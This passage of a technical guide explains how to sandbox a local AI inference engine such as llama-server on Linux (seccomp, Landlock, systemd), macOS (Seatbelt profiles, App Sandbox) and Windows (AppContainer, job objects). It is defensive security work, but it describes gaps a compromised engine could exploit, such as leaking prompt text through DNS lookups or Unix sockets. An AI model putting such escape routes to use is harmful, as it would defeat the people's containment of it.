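Any process can normally create a user namespace and use the capabilities inside it to reach parts of the kernel that were once open only to root. According to Dixon, this has exposed many flaws that could give ordinary users root's powers. Salaün notes that setting `no_new_privs` does not help, because the process gains these capabilities without starting a privileged program.

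Some systems therefore restrict user namespaces. Ubuntu 24.04 lets an ordinary program create one but uses AppArmor, another access-control system, to withhold the capabilities inside it unless the program has an approved profile. Without that profile, the call that creates the namespace succeeds but a later call that needs those capabilities fails, so a launcher has to check the result of every step. Some hardened kernels do not let ordinary users create user namespaces at all, and an administrator can disable them by setting `user.max_user_namespaces` to 0. Docker's default seccomp profile also blocks programs in a container from creating them.

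An ordinary user can still use `no_new_privs`, Landlock and seccomp when user namespaces are unavailable. In that case, mistral.rs continues with the remaining mechanisms. Its strictest network setting remains fully effective because it blocks `socket` through seccomp. An engine that has to accept clients cannot block `socket` entirely, but the narrower socket rule above also works without namespaces. Sandlock enforces its whole policy without them. It adds about 5 ms to start-up and had no measurable effect on the throughput of Redis, a database. The slowdown for an inference engine should also be negligible, because it spends most of its time on arithmetic and makes relatively few system calls.

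Without a private file tree, the engine can still check which files exist, and it can see the user's other processes. Losing the empty network namespace matters more, because the launcher then depends on getting the socket rule right. The administrator can often supply a private network from outside, through a system service or by starting the container without a network.

The sandbox itself should prevent the engine from creating user namespaces, since a compromised engine could use them to attack the kernel. A seccomp rule can block `unshare` and the namespace flags of `clone`. Landlock version 12 can block namespace creation more directly, and it can also deny the use of capabilities however the process obtained them.

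### Order, threads and errors

The launcher should apply the mechanisms in this order:

1. Close unneeded files and clean the environment.
2. Create the namespaces and build the file tree.
3. Drop capabilities and set `no_new_privs`.
4. Apply Landlock.
5. Install the seccomp filter.
6. Start the engine with `execve`.

The process sets up namespaces before it applies Landlock file rules or drops its capabilities, because it cannot mount anything after either step. seccomp comes last because a strict filter would refuse calls that the earlier steps use. A comment in localgpt's code gives this reason, although localgpt's own filter is too lenient for the order to matter.

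Linux attaches seccomp filters and Landlock rules to a single thread, and only threads and processes that it creates afterwards inherit them. A single unconfined thread defeats the sandbox, because threads share memory and an attacker who controls a confined thread can change what the unconfined one does. This is mainly a risk for engines that confine themselves, since a library may have started a thread before the engine applies the restrictions. seccomp has an option that applies a filter to every thread at once, and Landlock gained one in version 8. On older kernels, the engine has to apply Landlock before it creates any threads.

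An external launcher avoids the problem because `execve` ends every thread except the one that called it, and the engine starts with that thread's restrictions. A launcher written in Go has to lock its work to one thread from the first restriction until `execve`, because Go's runtime starts threads by itself and can move work between them.

The launcher also has to choose what happens when the engine makes a forbidden call. Landlock always returns an error, but seccomp can also kill the process. Killing it stops an attack at the first forbidden call and leaves a clear trace in the logs, but a harmless library update that tries a new call would also take down the server. If seccomp returns an error instead, well-written code can carry on without the feature, but an attacker can keep trying other calls.

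localgpt and mistral.rs both return errors. This is the better default for calls that ordinary code might try, such as `socket` or `clone3`. Killing is reasonable for calls that an engine has no use for, such as those that load kernel modules. The launcher should then choose the option that kills the whole process, because seccomp can also kill only the offending thread, which leaves the rest running in an unpredictable state.

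### The same controls from systemd

systemd can apply many of these controls before it starts the engine. The engine needs no changes, and the administrator can read the policy in a short text file.

| Setting | What it denies | How it works, and its limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `NoNewPrivileges=yes` | New rights through programs such as `sudo` | Sets the `no_new_privs` flag |
| `CapabilityBoundingSet=` (left empty) | The powers of root | Drops all capabilities |
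| `ProtectSystem=strict` | Writing to most of the file tree | Mount namespace; does not cover `/dev`, `/proc` and `/sys` |
| `ProtectHome=yes` | Access to home directories | Mount namespace |
| `PrivateNetwork=yes` | The host's network, including local TCP clients | Network namespace |
| `IPAddressDeny=any` | Internet traffic in both directions, apart from listed exceptions | BPF program that checks addresses |
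| `RestrictAddressFamilies=AF_INET` | New sockets other than IPv4 | seccomp; cannot tell TCP from UDP |
| `SystemCallFilter=~connect` | The listed system calls | seccomp; kills the process unless told to return an error |
| `NoExecPaths=/` | Running programs outside the paths in `ExecPaths=` | Mount namespace |
| `RestrictNamespaces=yes` | Creating or joining namespaces | seccomp |

`IPAddressDeny` filters traffic by IP address, which Landlock and seccomp do not. Combined with an exception for 127.0.0.1, it keeps other machines from reaching the engine even if the engine starts listening on every interface. If the kernel or container software lacks the necessary BPF support, the setting has no effect, and systemd may start the service anyway.

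`SystemCallFilter` cannot filter by system call arguments, so it cannot allow new threads while blocking new processes. A service file can restrict which programs may run, but the engine can still make copies of itself. Blocking all child processes requires a launcher with its own filter. For Landlock alone, setpriv, a small command-line launcher, may be enough. Landlock's newsletter lists it as supporting Landlock since version 2.40.

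These settings work best in a system service, which an administrator installs. systemd also runs services for individual users, but the settings that rely on mount or network namespaces then need user namespaces, which are subject to the restrictions described above.

### The worked example on Linux

On Linux, the llama-server policy from the previous section takes a service file and a small launcher, here called `engine-launch`. The service file handles addresses, accounts and memory:

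```
[Service]
ExecStart=/usr/local/libexec/engine-launch \
  /opt/llama/llama-server --model /models/example/weights.gguf \
  --device none --host 127.0.0.1 --port 8080 \
  --offline --cache-ram 2048

# Environment: systemd's few defaults, plus the new API key
EnvironmentFile=/run/engine/api-key.env

# Privileges: a temporary ordinary user with no capabilities
DynamicUser=yes
CapabilityBoundingSet=
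NoNewPrivileges=yes

# File reads: no home directories
ProtectHome=yes

# File writes: most of the file tree is read-only
ProtectSystem=strict

# Devices: only basic ones, such as the random number source
PrivateDevices=yes

# Connections: no traffic except with 127.0.0.1
IPAddressDeny=any
IPAddressAllow=127.0.0.1

# Memory: a fixed cap, and no crash dumps that might hold prompts
MemoryMax=10G
LimitCORE=0
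```

The launcher then adds the rules that systemd cannot express. In pseudocode:

```
close_all_files_except(0, 1, 2)       # open files
set_no_new_privs()                    # privileges

r = landlock_ruleset(handles = [all file access up to version 6,
                                TCP bind, TCP connect,
                                outside signals,
                                outside abstract sockets])
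r.allow(run + read, [llama_server, dynamic_loader])
                                      # processes: no other programs
r.allow(read, [libraries, system_files, weights_file])
                                      # file reads: nothing else
                                      # file writes: no rule, so none
r.allow(TCP bind, port 8080)          # incoming: no other chosen port
                                      # outgoing TCP: no rule, so none
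r.apply()

f = seccomp_filter(default = allow)
f.kill(calls from another architecture)
f.error(EPERM, socket unless IPv4 and plain TCP)
                                      # outgoing: no UDP or name lookups
f.error(EPERM, connect)               # outgoing: not even loopback
f.error(EPERM, sends with the Fast Open flag)
                                      # outgoing: no hidden connect
f.error(ENOSYS, io_uring_setup)       # outgoing: no way round the filter
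f.error(EPERM, fork, vfork, clone unless for a thread)
                                      # processes: no children
f.error(ENOSYS, clone3)               # processes: fall back to clone
f.error(EPERM, changes to permissions, owners and timestamps)
                                      # file writes: metadata
f.error(EPERM, unshare, setns, mount, bpf, ptrace)
                                      # privileges: less kernel exposed
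f.install()

execve(llama_server, arguments)
```

Every call in the launcher can fail, and the pseudocode leaves out the checks. Plain TCP here means a stream socket with protocol number 0 (the default) or 6 (TCP). The temporary user also needs permission to read the weights file.

Several denials have two layers. If the BPF address filter is missing, the launcher's rules still prevent the engine from connecting out. If someone leaves out `ProtectHome`, Landlock still keeps the engine from reading the SSH keys. But only the launcher's filter prevents child processes, and only the service file caps memory and keeps the engine on 127.0.0.1. A mistake in one of these single-layer rules removes its protection completely, so they deserve the most careful testing.

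`execve` also stays allowed because the launcher needs it. Landlock limits it to llama-server and the dynamic loader, the system program that loads an engine's libraries. The loader can run other program files it can read, so the list of libraries should name individual files rather than all of `/usr/lib`. Any program run this way would replace the engine and inherit all its restrictions. A statically linked engine has its libraries built in, so it avoids this problem by not needing the loader.

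A user without administrator rights can run `engine-launch` directly. The engine then runs under that user's account and could listen on other network interfaces, so the machine's firewall has to block outside connections to port 8080. The launcher also has to clear the environment itself. systemd's per-user manager can usually still apply the memory cap.

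## Confining the engine on macOS

On macOS, a mechanism called Seatbelt can enforce most of the policy. A single text profile can stop the engine from making outgoing connections, writing files and launching new programs, while leaving one loopback port open to clients. Apple doesn't support profiles that other developers write, but it does support App Sandbox, a ready-made profile that developers adjust with on/off settings. App Sandbox cannot express the whole policy.

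### How Seatbelt decides

The macOS kernel has about 300 hooks, points where a security module can approve or refuse an operation. *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024) describes Seatbelt as one of these modules. Developers write a Seatbelt profile in SBPL, a small language based on Scheme. A system library compiles the profile into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and the kernel attaches the bytecode to the process.

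When a process makes a call that has a Seatbelt hook, the kernel takes these steps:

1. It translates the call into a named operation, such as `file-write-create` or `network-outbound`.
2. It checks the operation against Apple's platform policy, which applies to every process. If that policy refuses, the call fails.
3. It looks for the process's own profile. If there is none, the call goes ahead.
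4. It runs the profile's bytecode for that operation, testing conditions such as the file path or port, until it reaches an instruction to allow or deny.

A refused call normally fails with the error EPERM, and the kernel logs the refusal. The hook receives the details of the operation, so Seatbelt can check file paths and network addresses, which a seccomp filter cannot read.

A process cannot remove its profile, and its children inherit it. Linux lets a process stack several filters and rulesets, but macOS allows only one profile per process, so that profile has to contain the whole policy. In the Apple forum thread *Restricting child process sandbox*, a developer reports that a child's attempt to set up its own sandbox fails if the parent already has one. A launcher started inside another sandbox, such as a coding agent's, will fail to set up its own for the same reason.

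A process can apply a profile only to itself, so the launcher cannot confine an engine that is already running. It can call the library function `sandbox_init` and then replace itself with the engine, or let the command `sandbox-exec` do both. Either way, the profile takes effect before the engine runs its first instruction. Chromium, the browser project behind Chrome, used to let its child processes collect system resources before it confined them. *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc*, by kerrnel and rsesek, describes a redesign that confines this warm-up phase too, because nobody knew exactly how many resources Apple's frameworks acquired during it.

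According to Apple's manual page *SANDBOX_INIT(3)*, the restrictions typically apply when a process acquires a resource, so the launcher has to close unneeded files on macOS as well.

### A profile for the worked example

This profile translates the llama-server policy into SBPL. The weights file is under `/opt` because macOS does not normally let users create a top-level `/models` directory.

```
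(version 1)
(deny default)        ; refuse whatever no rule below allows
(debug deny)          ; log each refusal

; Starting programs: the engine itself and nothing else.
; No process-fork rule, so no child processes.
(allow process-exec* (literal "/opt/llama/llama-server"))

; Reading files: system libraries, the engine, the weights.
(allow file-read-metadata)
(allow file-read*
  (literal "/")
  (literal "/dev/null")
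  (literal "/dev/urandom")
  (subpath "/System")
  (subpath "/usr/lib")
  (subpath "/opt/llama")
  (literal "/opt/models/example/weights.gguf"))
(allow file-map-executable
  (subpath "/System")
  (subpath "/usr/lib")
  (subpath "/opt/llama"))

; Writing files: no rule, so none.

; Incoming connections: one loopback port.
(allow network-bind network-inbound
  (local tcp "localhost:8080"))

; Outgoing connections: no rule, so none, not even to loopback.

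; Start-up: processor details, and signals to itself.
(allow sysctl-read)
(allow signal (target self))
```

The launcher cleans the environment, adds the API key, closes unneeded files and runs:

```
/usr/bin/sandbox-exec -f /opt/llama/engine.sb \
  /opt/llama/llama-server \
  --model /opt/models/example/weights.gguf \
  --device none --host 127.0.0.1 --port 8080 \
  --offline --cache-ram 2048
```

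In SBPL, `literal` matches one path and `subpath` matches a directory and everything below it. Seatbelt follows symbolic links before it compares paths, so a rule for `/tmp` has to name the real directory, `/private/tmp`. If several rules match, the last one applies, according to North Pole Security's *Sandbox Rules* (2026). *Sandbox Rules* documents a sandbox feature in Santa, a tool that controls which programs may run on a company's Macs.

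As on Linux, the launcher needs permission to start the engine, so the profile allows `process-exec*` for llama-server. The profile needs no special rule for threads because macOS creates threads and processes through different calls. In November 2026, a developer asked on Apple's *App Sandbox* forum whether denying `process-fork` also blocks `posix_spawn`, which creates a process and starts a program in one step. If it does not, the engine could start additional confined copies of itself, but not a shell.

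The network rule specifies an address as well as a port, which Landlock's rules cannot do. If a compromised engine tries to listen on every network interface, the kernel refuses.

The rule for `file-read-metadata` still lets the engine check which files exist in the user's home directory, though not read them. Without that rule, programs that look up each parent directory of a path can fail in confusing ways. The profile also has no rules for the graphics processor, which the section "Giving a confined engine the graphics processor" covers.

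A different build of llama-server may need a few more rules. Trail of Bits, a security company, recommends starting with a minimal profile that denies everything else and adding to it step by step. It also recommends separate profiles for subcommands that do different work, which suits the split between downloader and engine. With `(debug deny)` in the profile, the system log records the operation and the path or address for each refusal, so the missing rule is usually easy to write. But the engine may not need everything it tries to access, so the developer should check whether it runs without a rule before adding it.

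### Denying by default or allowing by default

A profile can also begin with `(allow default)` and then deny selected operations. Bazel, Google's build tool, confined compilers with such a profile, published by jmmv.dev (2019). The profile denied network access and file writes, then re-allowed loopback, Unix sockets and writes to a list of directories. Such a profile is short and rarely breaks the program, because it allows any operation its author did not think to deny.

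An attacker benefits from those omissions too. Muvon's *octomind* (2026), an AI coding assistant, allows everything by default except most file writes and any access to seven directories that hold credentials. It doesn't restrict network access or child processes, so the same profile around an inference engine would not stop the engine from sending prompts to another machine. octomind's list of credentials includes the settings for Kubernetes and Azure but not `~/Library/Keychains`, where macOS stores passwords. North Pole Security's built-in list of unreadable paths includes the keychains but not the Kubernetes or Azure settings.

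System services are harder to cover with a list of denials. macOS programs send requests to these services through a message system called Mach. A service can then do things for a program that the program's own sandbox forbids. In *How are child processes sandboxed?*, a developer found that a script started by a sandboxed app was sandboxed too, but another app that it asked the system to open was not. An engine under an allow-by-default profile could make the same kind of request even if the profile denied `process-fork` and `process-exec`. The worked profile prevents this by omitting the `mach-lookup` rule that the engine would need to find the services.

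Whoever writes an `(allow default)` profile has to know every operation that could cause harm, including those that Apple adds in later versions. Bazel's profile of this kind did deny ordinary outgoing connections, so North Pole Security's statement that such a profile "protects nothing" is too strong.

Profiles that deny by default can instead block reads that a program needs, and they can stop working after a macOS update. In *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that every sandboxed command failed with no output after an upgrade to macOS 26. The zsh shell had begun to read hardware details that the profile did not allow. Another developer, on Apple's *App Sandbox* forum, describes a small helper that failed before its own code ran because it could not open the root directory. The worked profile allows both kinds of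 read.

Starting from `(deny default)` also doesn't guarantee a narrow profile. Gas Town's *macOS sandbox-exec Research Report* (2026) includes an example profile for Node.js (a program that runs JavaScript) that denies by default but then allows `mach-lookup` for every service. Python needs similarly broad permissions. The profile that mistral.rs uses for model-written Python allows Mach and direct access to device drivers, according to its documentation. An engine written in Python, such as MLX-LM, would therefore probably need a wider profile than llama-server.

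For llama-server on a CPU, denying by default is the better choice. The engine uses few system services, so the list of permissions stays short, and omitting one causes a visible failure instead of a hidden gap in the sandbox.

### Loopback and name lookups

Seatbelt rules with `(remote ip "localhost:*")` let a program connect over loopback to other programs on the same machine and nowhere else. Profiles that use these rules often allow all Unix sockets as well, which can let data leave the machine, as the profile of Lix, a package manager, shows. On macOS, programs look up domain names through a Unix socket that belongs to the system service mDNSResponder, which sends the queries over the network. An engine that can reach the socket can put part of a prompt into a domain name, and the query will carry it to whoever runs that domain's name server.

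Bazel's 2019 profile and Gas Town's example both allow every Unix socket. Santa's simplified settings have the same gap, because turning on only the localhost option generates a profile that also allows Unix sockets and outgoing UDP to port 53, the usual port for name lookups. The administrator has to write the profile by hand if the engine should have no egress.

The example profile blocks all outgoing traffic, including over Unix sockets. llama-server should listen on `127.0.0.1` rather than `localhost`, because Lix's developers found that looking up even `localhost` requires the system's name-lookup service, which the profile blocks.

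Gas Town's local tests on macOS 15 are weaker evidence for these denials than they appear. Under a profile that denied by default, the download tool curl failed to reach an outside host, but its exit code of 6 means the name lookup failed, so curl never tried to connect. In another test, a program that should have been unable to read `/etc/passwd` ended with code 134, which means it aborted, perhaps before it tried to read the file. The test of program starts is more convincing because the same shell session could run `echo` but not `ls`.

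### App Sandbox and helper processes

App Sandbox uses Seatbelt too, but Apple writes the profile. The developer signs the program with entitlements, which are settings that macOS reads from the signature. The entitlement `com.apple.security.app-sandbox` turns the sandbox on, and others allow specific kinds of access that it would otherwise block. Apple requires App Sandbox for programs in the Mac App Store.

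Apple's *Security entitlements* defines two on-or-off entitlements for network access. `com.apple.security.network.client` lets the program open outgoing connections, and `com.apple.security.network.server` lets it listen for incoming ones. Neither distinguishes loopback from the outside network. tonygo.netlify.app's *how to find pre defined rules in macos sandbox profiles* traces the client entitlement to a rule in Apple's files that allows connections to any IP address.

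An engine that only answers requests can have the server entitlement without the client one. This blocks outgoing connections, which is the most important part of the policy. But it doesn't restrict who can connect to the engine, so the machine's firewall has to block connections from outside.

The other denials are weaker:

| | Custom Seatbelt profile | App Sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple's support | None | Full |
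| Preparing the engine | No changes | Packaging and signing with entitlements |
| Outgoing connections | None, loopback only, or wider | All or none |
| Incoming connections | Chosen address and port | All or none |
| File writes | None, or chosen paths | Always allowed in the program's container |
| Child processes | Can deny them | Allowed, with the same sandbox |
| Memory cap | No | No |

The container in the table is a private directory that macOS creates for each sandboxed app. Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* states that the app can read and write there without restriction, so the weights file should stay elsewhere. The user could choose the file in an Open dialog, with an entitlement that gives the app read-only access.

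The engine's permissions depend on how the app's helper processes are arranged. If a chat app includes llama-server and starts it as a child process, Apple requires that embedded command-line tool to inherit the app's sandbox. *Sandboxed Helper Tool Crashing in `libsystem_secinit`* (2019) adds that the tool must have exactly two entitlements, one that turns on App Sandbox and `com.apple.security.inherit`, which applies the parent's settings. If the app has the network client entitlement so that it can download models, the engine has network access too.

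Apple's solution is an XPC service, a separate program bundled in the app but with its own entitlements. The service can start llama-server as a child process, so the engine inherits the service's narrow sandbox instead of the app's. The downloader stays in the main app.

The engine can run without the server entitlement. Apple's developer support explains in *Access Unix Socket from App Sandbox* that parts of one app can communicate through a Unix socket in an app group container, a directory they share. llama-server could listen there while a small relay in the main app accepts clients on a loopback port. Clients from other developers need the relay because App Sandbox blocks most other Unix sockets.

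Stopping the helper also takes care, because a child process may keep running. A developer on Apple's *App Sandbox* forum tested a process that detached itself from its parent on macOS 15.6.1, and it kept running after the parent exited. The test did not use a sandbox, but App Sandbox lets a process start child processes, so a compromised engine might leave one behind in the same way. The child would still be sandboxed, with whatever network access the engine had.

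In *Crashing in sandbox-exec (FB16964888)*, an Apple developer support engineer who signs as Quinn writes that code outside an app can use App Sandbox. Gas Town, however, rejects App Sandbox for command-line tools on the grounds that only an app bundle can use it. App Sandbox also requires the developer to sign the engine with the right entitlements, so a launcher cannot apply it to an arbitrary copy of llama-server.

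### What Seatbelt does not limit

Seatbelt allows or denies operations but does not track how much memory or processor time a process uses, or how many processes it has. On macOS, mistral.rs accepts settings that cap these, but its documentation states that Seatbelt does not enforce the caps and recommends a container or virtual machine to anyone who needs hard limits.

mistral.rs also avoids the ordinary Unix resource limits on macOS. Its server already runs many threads, and setting the limits would force it to start Python in a less safe way. A small launcher with one thread does not have this problem and can set limits on itself just before it starts the engine. It should test that a memory limit actually holds. Otherwise, the launcher can stay alive in a separate process, watch the engine's memory use and stop the engine if it grows too large. This reacts more slowly than a kernel cap,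 and a sudden burst could still slow the whole machine. In the worked example, denying `process-fork` makes a cap on the number of processes unnecessary.

By default, Seatbelt also lets a process continue after a denied call. A custom profile can kill the process instead by adding `(with send-signal SIGKILL)` to a deny rule. As on Linux, this suits only operations that the engine would never attempt in normal use.

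### Relying on a deprecated interface

Apple deprecated `sandbox_init` in macOS 10.8 (2012) and tells developers in the manual page to adopt App Sandbox instead. In *Crashing in sandbox-exec (FB16964888)*, Quinn says that Apple has never documented SBPL for other developers, so it is "not considered API", and that Apple's developer support does not help with custom profiles. Quinn acknowledges that the major browsers use the same library. Apple's engineers regularly have to choose between improving such internal parts and keeping other companies' products working.

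Many current tools use `sandbox-exec` or the mechanism beneath it despite that risk. Gas Town lists Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Bazel and Chromium as examples. goose, another AI agent, combines `sandbox-exec` with a local proxy that filters outgoing connections. Docker Model Runner has its own profile. "Judging released engines by how they are confined" examines that profile and a flaw in it. Santa added its Seatbelt feature in 2026, fourteen years after the deprecation.

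Gas Town concludes that the deprecation is cosmetic, because Apple's own services depend on Seatbelt. That dependence is a good reason to expect the kernel part to stay, but a weaker reason to expect other developers to keep their access to it. Apple removed some of that access in 2026. `sandbox_init` used to offer ready-made profiles with names such as `kSBXProfileNoInternet`. Janiyan (2026), in *sandbox-darwin.c*, reports that OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins, no longer compiled with Apple's tools for macOS 27 because one of these names was missing. According to the new manual page, programs built for macOS 27 or later must not use the named profiles, and the system will kill any that try.

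Custom profiles do not use those names. On a test version of macOS 27, Janiyan found that `sandbox_init` itself was still present. The repaired OpenSSH compiled, but only because its build script detected that the profile was missing and left the sandbox out. A user of that build gets less protection than before and may never know. Schwarze (2026), in *sandbox-darwin.c*, rejected the same approach for mandoc, the program that displays manual pages on macOS. Schwarze removed mandoc's macOS sandbox entirely, because code for a sandbox that switches itself off could give users a false sense of security.

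A product that relies on a custom profile therefore has to plan for that profile to stop working. If the profile is invalid, `sandbox_init` returns an error and `sandbox-exec` does not start the engine, so the failure is visible unless the launcher retries without the sandbox. Operation names can differ between versions of macOS, so the developers should run the engine and check that its denials still work on each test version before release. They should also decide in advance what would replace the profile. App Sandbox can still block outbound network traffic, but not child processes or writes to the container. A Linux virtual machine can enforce the whole policy, but it uses more memory and makes access to the graphics processor more complicated.

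The custom profile is still the better choice for confining an unmodified llama-server, because it can enforce every denial in the worked example except the memory cap. A company that ships its own signed app has more reason to choose App Sandbox, particularly if it cannot respond quickly when a macOS update breaks a profile.

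## Confining the engine on Windows, and the three systems compared

On Windows, most of the policy depends on the identity the engine runs under. The launcher starts the engine in an AppContainer, a sandbox with its own identity and access to very little. Two smaller mechanisms prevent the engine from creating child processes and cap its memory. An ordinary user can set all of this up. Loopback is the difficult part, because Windows by default blocks local clients from connecting to a server inside an AppContainer.

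### Tokens and access lists

Every Windows process has a token, a kernel record of the user's privileges and of the security identifiers (SIDs) for the user and their groups. Every file has an access list, whose entries grant or refuse kinds of access to particular SIDs. When a process opens a file, the kernel compares the token with the list. It does the same for other objects, such as processes and the registry keys that hold Windows settings.

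Normally the engine's token is a copy of the user's. The mechanisms below either change the token or attach separate limits to the process.

### AppContainer and its stricter variant

An AppContainer token contains an additional SID, which Windows derives from a name that the launcher chooses. For a process with this token, the kernel opens a file only if the file's access list allows both the user and either the container's SID or a group the container belongs to. The access list on a user's SSH keys normally has no entry for any container, so the engine cannot read them even though it runs under the user's account.

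Microsoft lists similar restrictions on the registry, other processes, and devices such as the camera and microphone. MalwareTech's *Advanced Desktop Application Sandboxing via AppContainer* (2015) notes that the kernel makes these checks, whereas some older sandboxes ran theirs inside the confined program.

An ordinary AppContainer can still read system files, installed programs and parts of the registry, because Windows grants that access to a group it belongs to, ALL APPLICATION PACKAGES. The stricter variant, a less-privileged AppContainer (LPAC), belongs to a narrower group instead. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is a newer Microsoft sandbox for code that AI agents run. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) examines its source code and reports that MXC selects LPAC with a single attribute when it creates the process. llama-server on a CPU is a good candidate for LPAC because it uses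 few Windows services, although a particular build may need an extra permission or two.

AppContainer blocks most file writes, but the engine can still write to a private folder and a private part of the registry that Windows creates for each container. Windows does not run programs from that folder at login, and the launcher can delete it after each run.

An engine in an AppContainer can still start `cmd.exe`, the Windows command shell, as a child process, because containers may read and run system programs. The shell stays in the same container, but the policy allows no shell at all.

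### Network capabilities and firewall rules

A capability is an additional SID in the token, and it grants one class of access. Microsoft's *Create Process in Sandbox* lists three for networking. `internetClient` allows outgoing connections to the internet, `internetClientServer` allows both incoming and outgoing connections, and `privateNetworkClientServer` covers home and work networks. A container without any of these has no network access, so the launcher denies egress by granting none.

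The Windows firewall enforces this rule (Forshaw, 2021). Forshaw, of Google's security research team Project Zero, found a configuration fault in the firewall that let a process in an AppContainer reach the network anyway. Microsoft (2023) describes AppContainer as a security boundary but decided that this fault did not merit a security bulletin. The network block should therefore be tested on each machine, whatever the token contains.

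Name lookups need a separate test because Windows programs usually look up domain names through a system service, and the resulting traffic comes from that service, much as it does on macOS.

An administrator can also write firewall rules that apply to one program, identified by its path, or to one container. According to Holmwood, MXC uses container rules to allow or block particular hosts. An engine that should reach no hosts doesn't need such a rule, but an administrator can add a block rule as a second layer.

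A program rule is more useful for an engine outside an AppContainer. It can block all outgoing traffic to other machines, and local clients can still connect because the firewall normally leaves ordinary programs' loopback traffic alone. But a compromised engine could also use loopback to pass data to a local web proxy.

### Restricted tokens and integrity levels

A restricted token is a copy of the user's token with some rights removed. The launcher can delete privileges from it and mark groups so that they can be used to deny access but not to grant it. If the launcher also adds a list of restricting SIDs, the kernel checks access twice, once with the normal SIDs and once with the restricting ones, and both checks must succeed. In a write-restricted token, the second check applies only to writes, so the engine can read the user's files but can change only what the restricting SIDs allow.

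Restricted tokens enforce the privilege denial and can enforce the file-write denial, but they do not reliably control network access. Creating one from the user's own token requires no administrator rights. This fits Chromium's sandbox design principle that the sandbox should work even for users who cannot obtain those rights.

An integrity level is a rank that Windows attaches to tokens and objects. Most programs and files are at Medium. By default, a process at Low cannot write to anything at Medium, even if the access list would allow it, and cannot inject code into a process there. This blocks most file writes, but some folders are also at Low, and the process can still read the user's files and use the network. Any process can start a child at a lower level.

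AppContainer processes always run at Low integrity, so an engine in an AppContainer gains little from a restricted token unless the launcher runs with administrator rights. In that case, the launcher should remove the administrators group and the extra privileges from the token before starting the engine. It is better not to run the launcher as an administrator.

### Child processes and job objects

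When the launcher creates a process, it can attach a list of attributes. Microsoft's *UpdateProcThreadAttribute function (processthreadsapi.h)* documents the call that fills this list. One attribute sets a child-process policy, and if the launcher sets it to "restricted", the kernel blocks the engine from creating other processes. The engine can still create threads because Windows creates them through a different call.

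The policy depends on the rest of the sandbox. If the engine could take control of one of the user's other programs, it could make that program start a shell, and it could also ask a system service to start one. AppContainer blocks access to other programs' processes and to many of those services, so the two mechanisms should be used together.

A job object is a container for processes that limits their number, resources and lifetime. Three settings are useful for an engine:

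- An active-process limit of one prevents children, which adds a second layer to the child-process policy.
- A memory limit supplies the cap in the worked example.
- A kill-on-close setting ends the engine when the last handle to the job closes, so the engine cannot outlive a launcher that crashes.

Child processes join their parent's job automatically unless the job allows them to leave. A job can also restrict use of the clipboard and desktop, but it doesn't control which files the engine opens or which hosts it contacts. An engine confined only by a job object can therefore read the user's SSH keys and send them anywhere. Docker Model Runner uses job objects on Windows, and "Judging released engines by how they are confined" discusses how much protection they provide.

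| Mechanism | Egress | File writes | Child processes | Extra privileges | Administrator needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AppContainer or LPAC, no network capabilities | Denies | Denies outside its private folder | Allows, in the same container | Limits what the user's rights can reach | No |
| Restricted token | No effect | Can deny | No effect | Removes them | No |
| Low integrity level | No effect | Denies most | No effect | Blocks writing to higher-level processes | No |
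| Child-process policy | No effect | No effect | Denies | No effect | No |
| Job object | No effect | No effect | Denies, with a limit of one | No effect | No |
| Firewall rule | Denies, except loopback for ordinary programs | No effect | No effect | No effect | Yes |

### Reaching a server inside an AppContainer

Unlike a Linux network namespace, an AppContainer has no private network stack. It shares the machine's addresses and port numbers, and Windows filters its traffic. By default, the container and programs outside it cannot connect to each other over loopback. Programs that share one container identity can reach each other.

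llama-server would therefore start, listen on 127.0.0.1 and receive nothing from the user's chat program. There are several ways round this.

An administrator can exempt the container from the loopback block. Microsoft's *NetworkIsolationSetAppContainerConfig function (netfw.h)* documents the call that does this and describes it as intended for debugging. A launcher has to read the existing list of exempt containers first and include them in the new list, or other programs lose their exemptions. The Docs.rs documentation for *rappct 0.13.3*, an open-source AppContainer toolkit, includes an example that adds an exemption automatically.

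The exemption is too permissive for this policy because it lets the engine open connections to local programs. Accepting clients also requires a special mode of the Windows tool `CheckNetIsolation`, which must keep running with administrator rights while the server is in use. That is acceptable on a developer's test machine but a poor basis for a product.

A second approach puts a small bridge program in the same container as the engine. A relay outside the container listens on 127.0.0.1 port 8080, the address clients use to reach the server. It passes each request to the bridge through a pipe (a one-way channel between processes) that the launcher opened in advance. The bridge then connects to llama-server over loopback, which Windows permits because both are in the same container. The engine has to use another port, such as 8081, because the relay occupies 8080.

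This approach needs no administrator rights and no change to the engine. It also keeps outgoing loopback connections to other programs blocked. However, it requires two extra programs, and a compromised engine could probably take over the bridge because they share an identity. The bridge therefore needs the same ban on child processes, and the relay should treat everything from the bridge as untrusted. Since the design relies on details of Windows' loopback filtering, its developers should test it on every Windows version they support.

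A simpler option for an engine's own developers is to have it answer requests through a named pipe, a Windows channel that programs open by name and that has its own access list. llama-server can listen on a Unix domain socket, which Windows also supports, but this would need testing from inside an AppContainer.

The last option replaces AppContainer with a write-restricted token, a child-process policy, a job object and a firewall rule. Existing clients then work without a relay, but the engine can read all the user's files and connect to local programs, and the child-process ban is easier to evade. For a launcher meant to protect prompts and keys, the bridge is worth the extra code.

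### Granting and withdrawing the weights file

To let the engine read its weights, the launcher gives the container's SID read access in the weights file's access list. The file's owner can do this without administrator rights. Windows normally lets a program open a file by its full path even if it cannot list the folders above, so an entry on the file itself is enough. MalwareTech's sample program does the same with a single text file on the desktop.

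The launcher withdraws access by removing the entry. It should stop the engine first, because an engine that already has the weights open can continue to read them.

If the launcher crashes before removing its access-list entry, the entry remains. MXC has the same problem when it edits access lists. According to Holmwood, MXC records each change on disk, reverses the changes on exit, and at the next start cleans up any that remain from an earlier crash. On some systems, MXC can instead register the permitted paths with BFS, a Windows component that controls a container's file access at run time. This leaves the files' own access lists unchanged, and one command clears all the grants. In the June 2026 source, however, a standard build of MXC left out the code that drives BFS directly.

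A leftover entry matters because the same container name always produces the same SID, so any later program the user runs in a container of that name would also have the old grants. Using a random name for each run avoids this.

Random container names do not suit a model store that is protected from changes by the user's own programs, the setup recommended in "Listing what the engine needs and what to deny". A user who cannot change those files usually cannot edit their access lists either, so an installer with administrator rights has to choose a fixed container name and grant it read access once. The grant is permanent, but it covers only reading the model, which is rarely secret. Microsoft warns against a name that matches an installed app's package, because the sandbox could then receive that app's permissions, and Microsoft's sandbox call rejects such names.

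### The worked example on Windows

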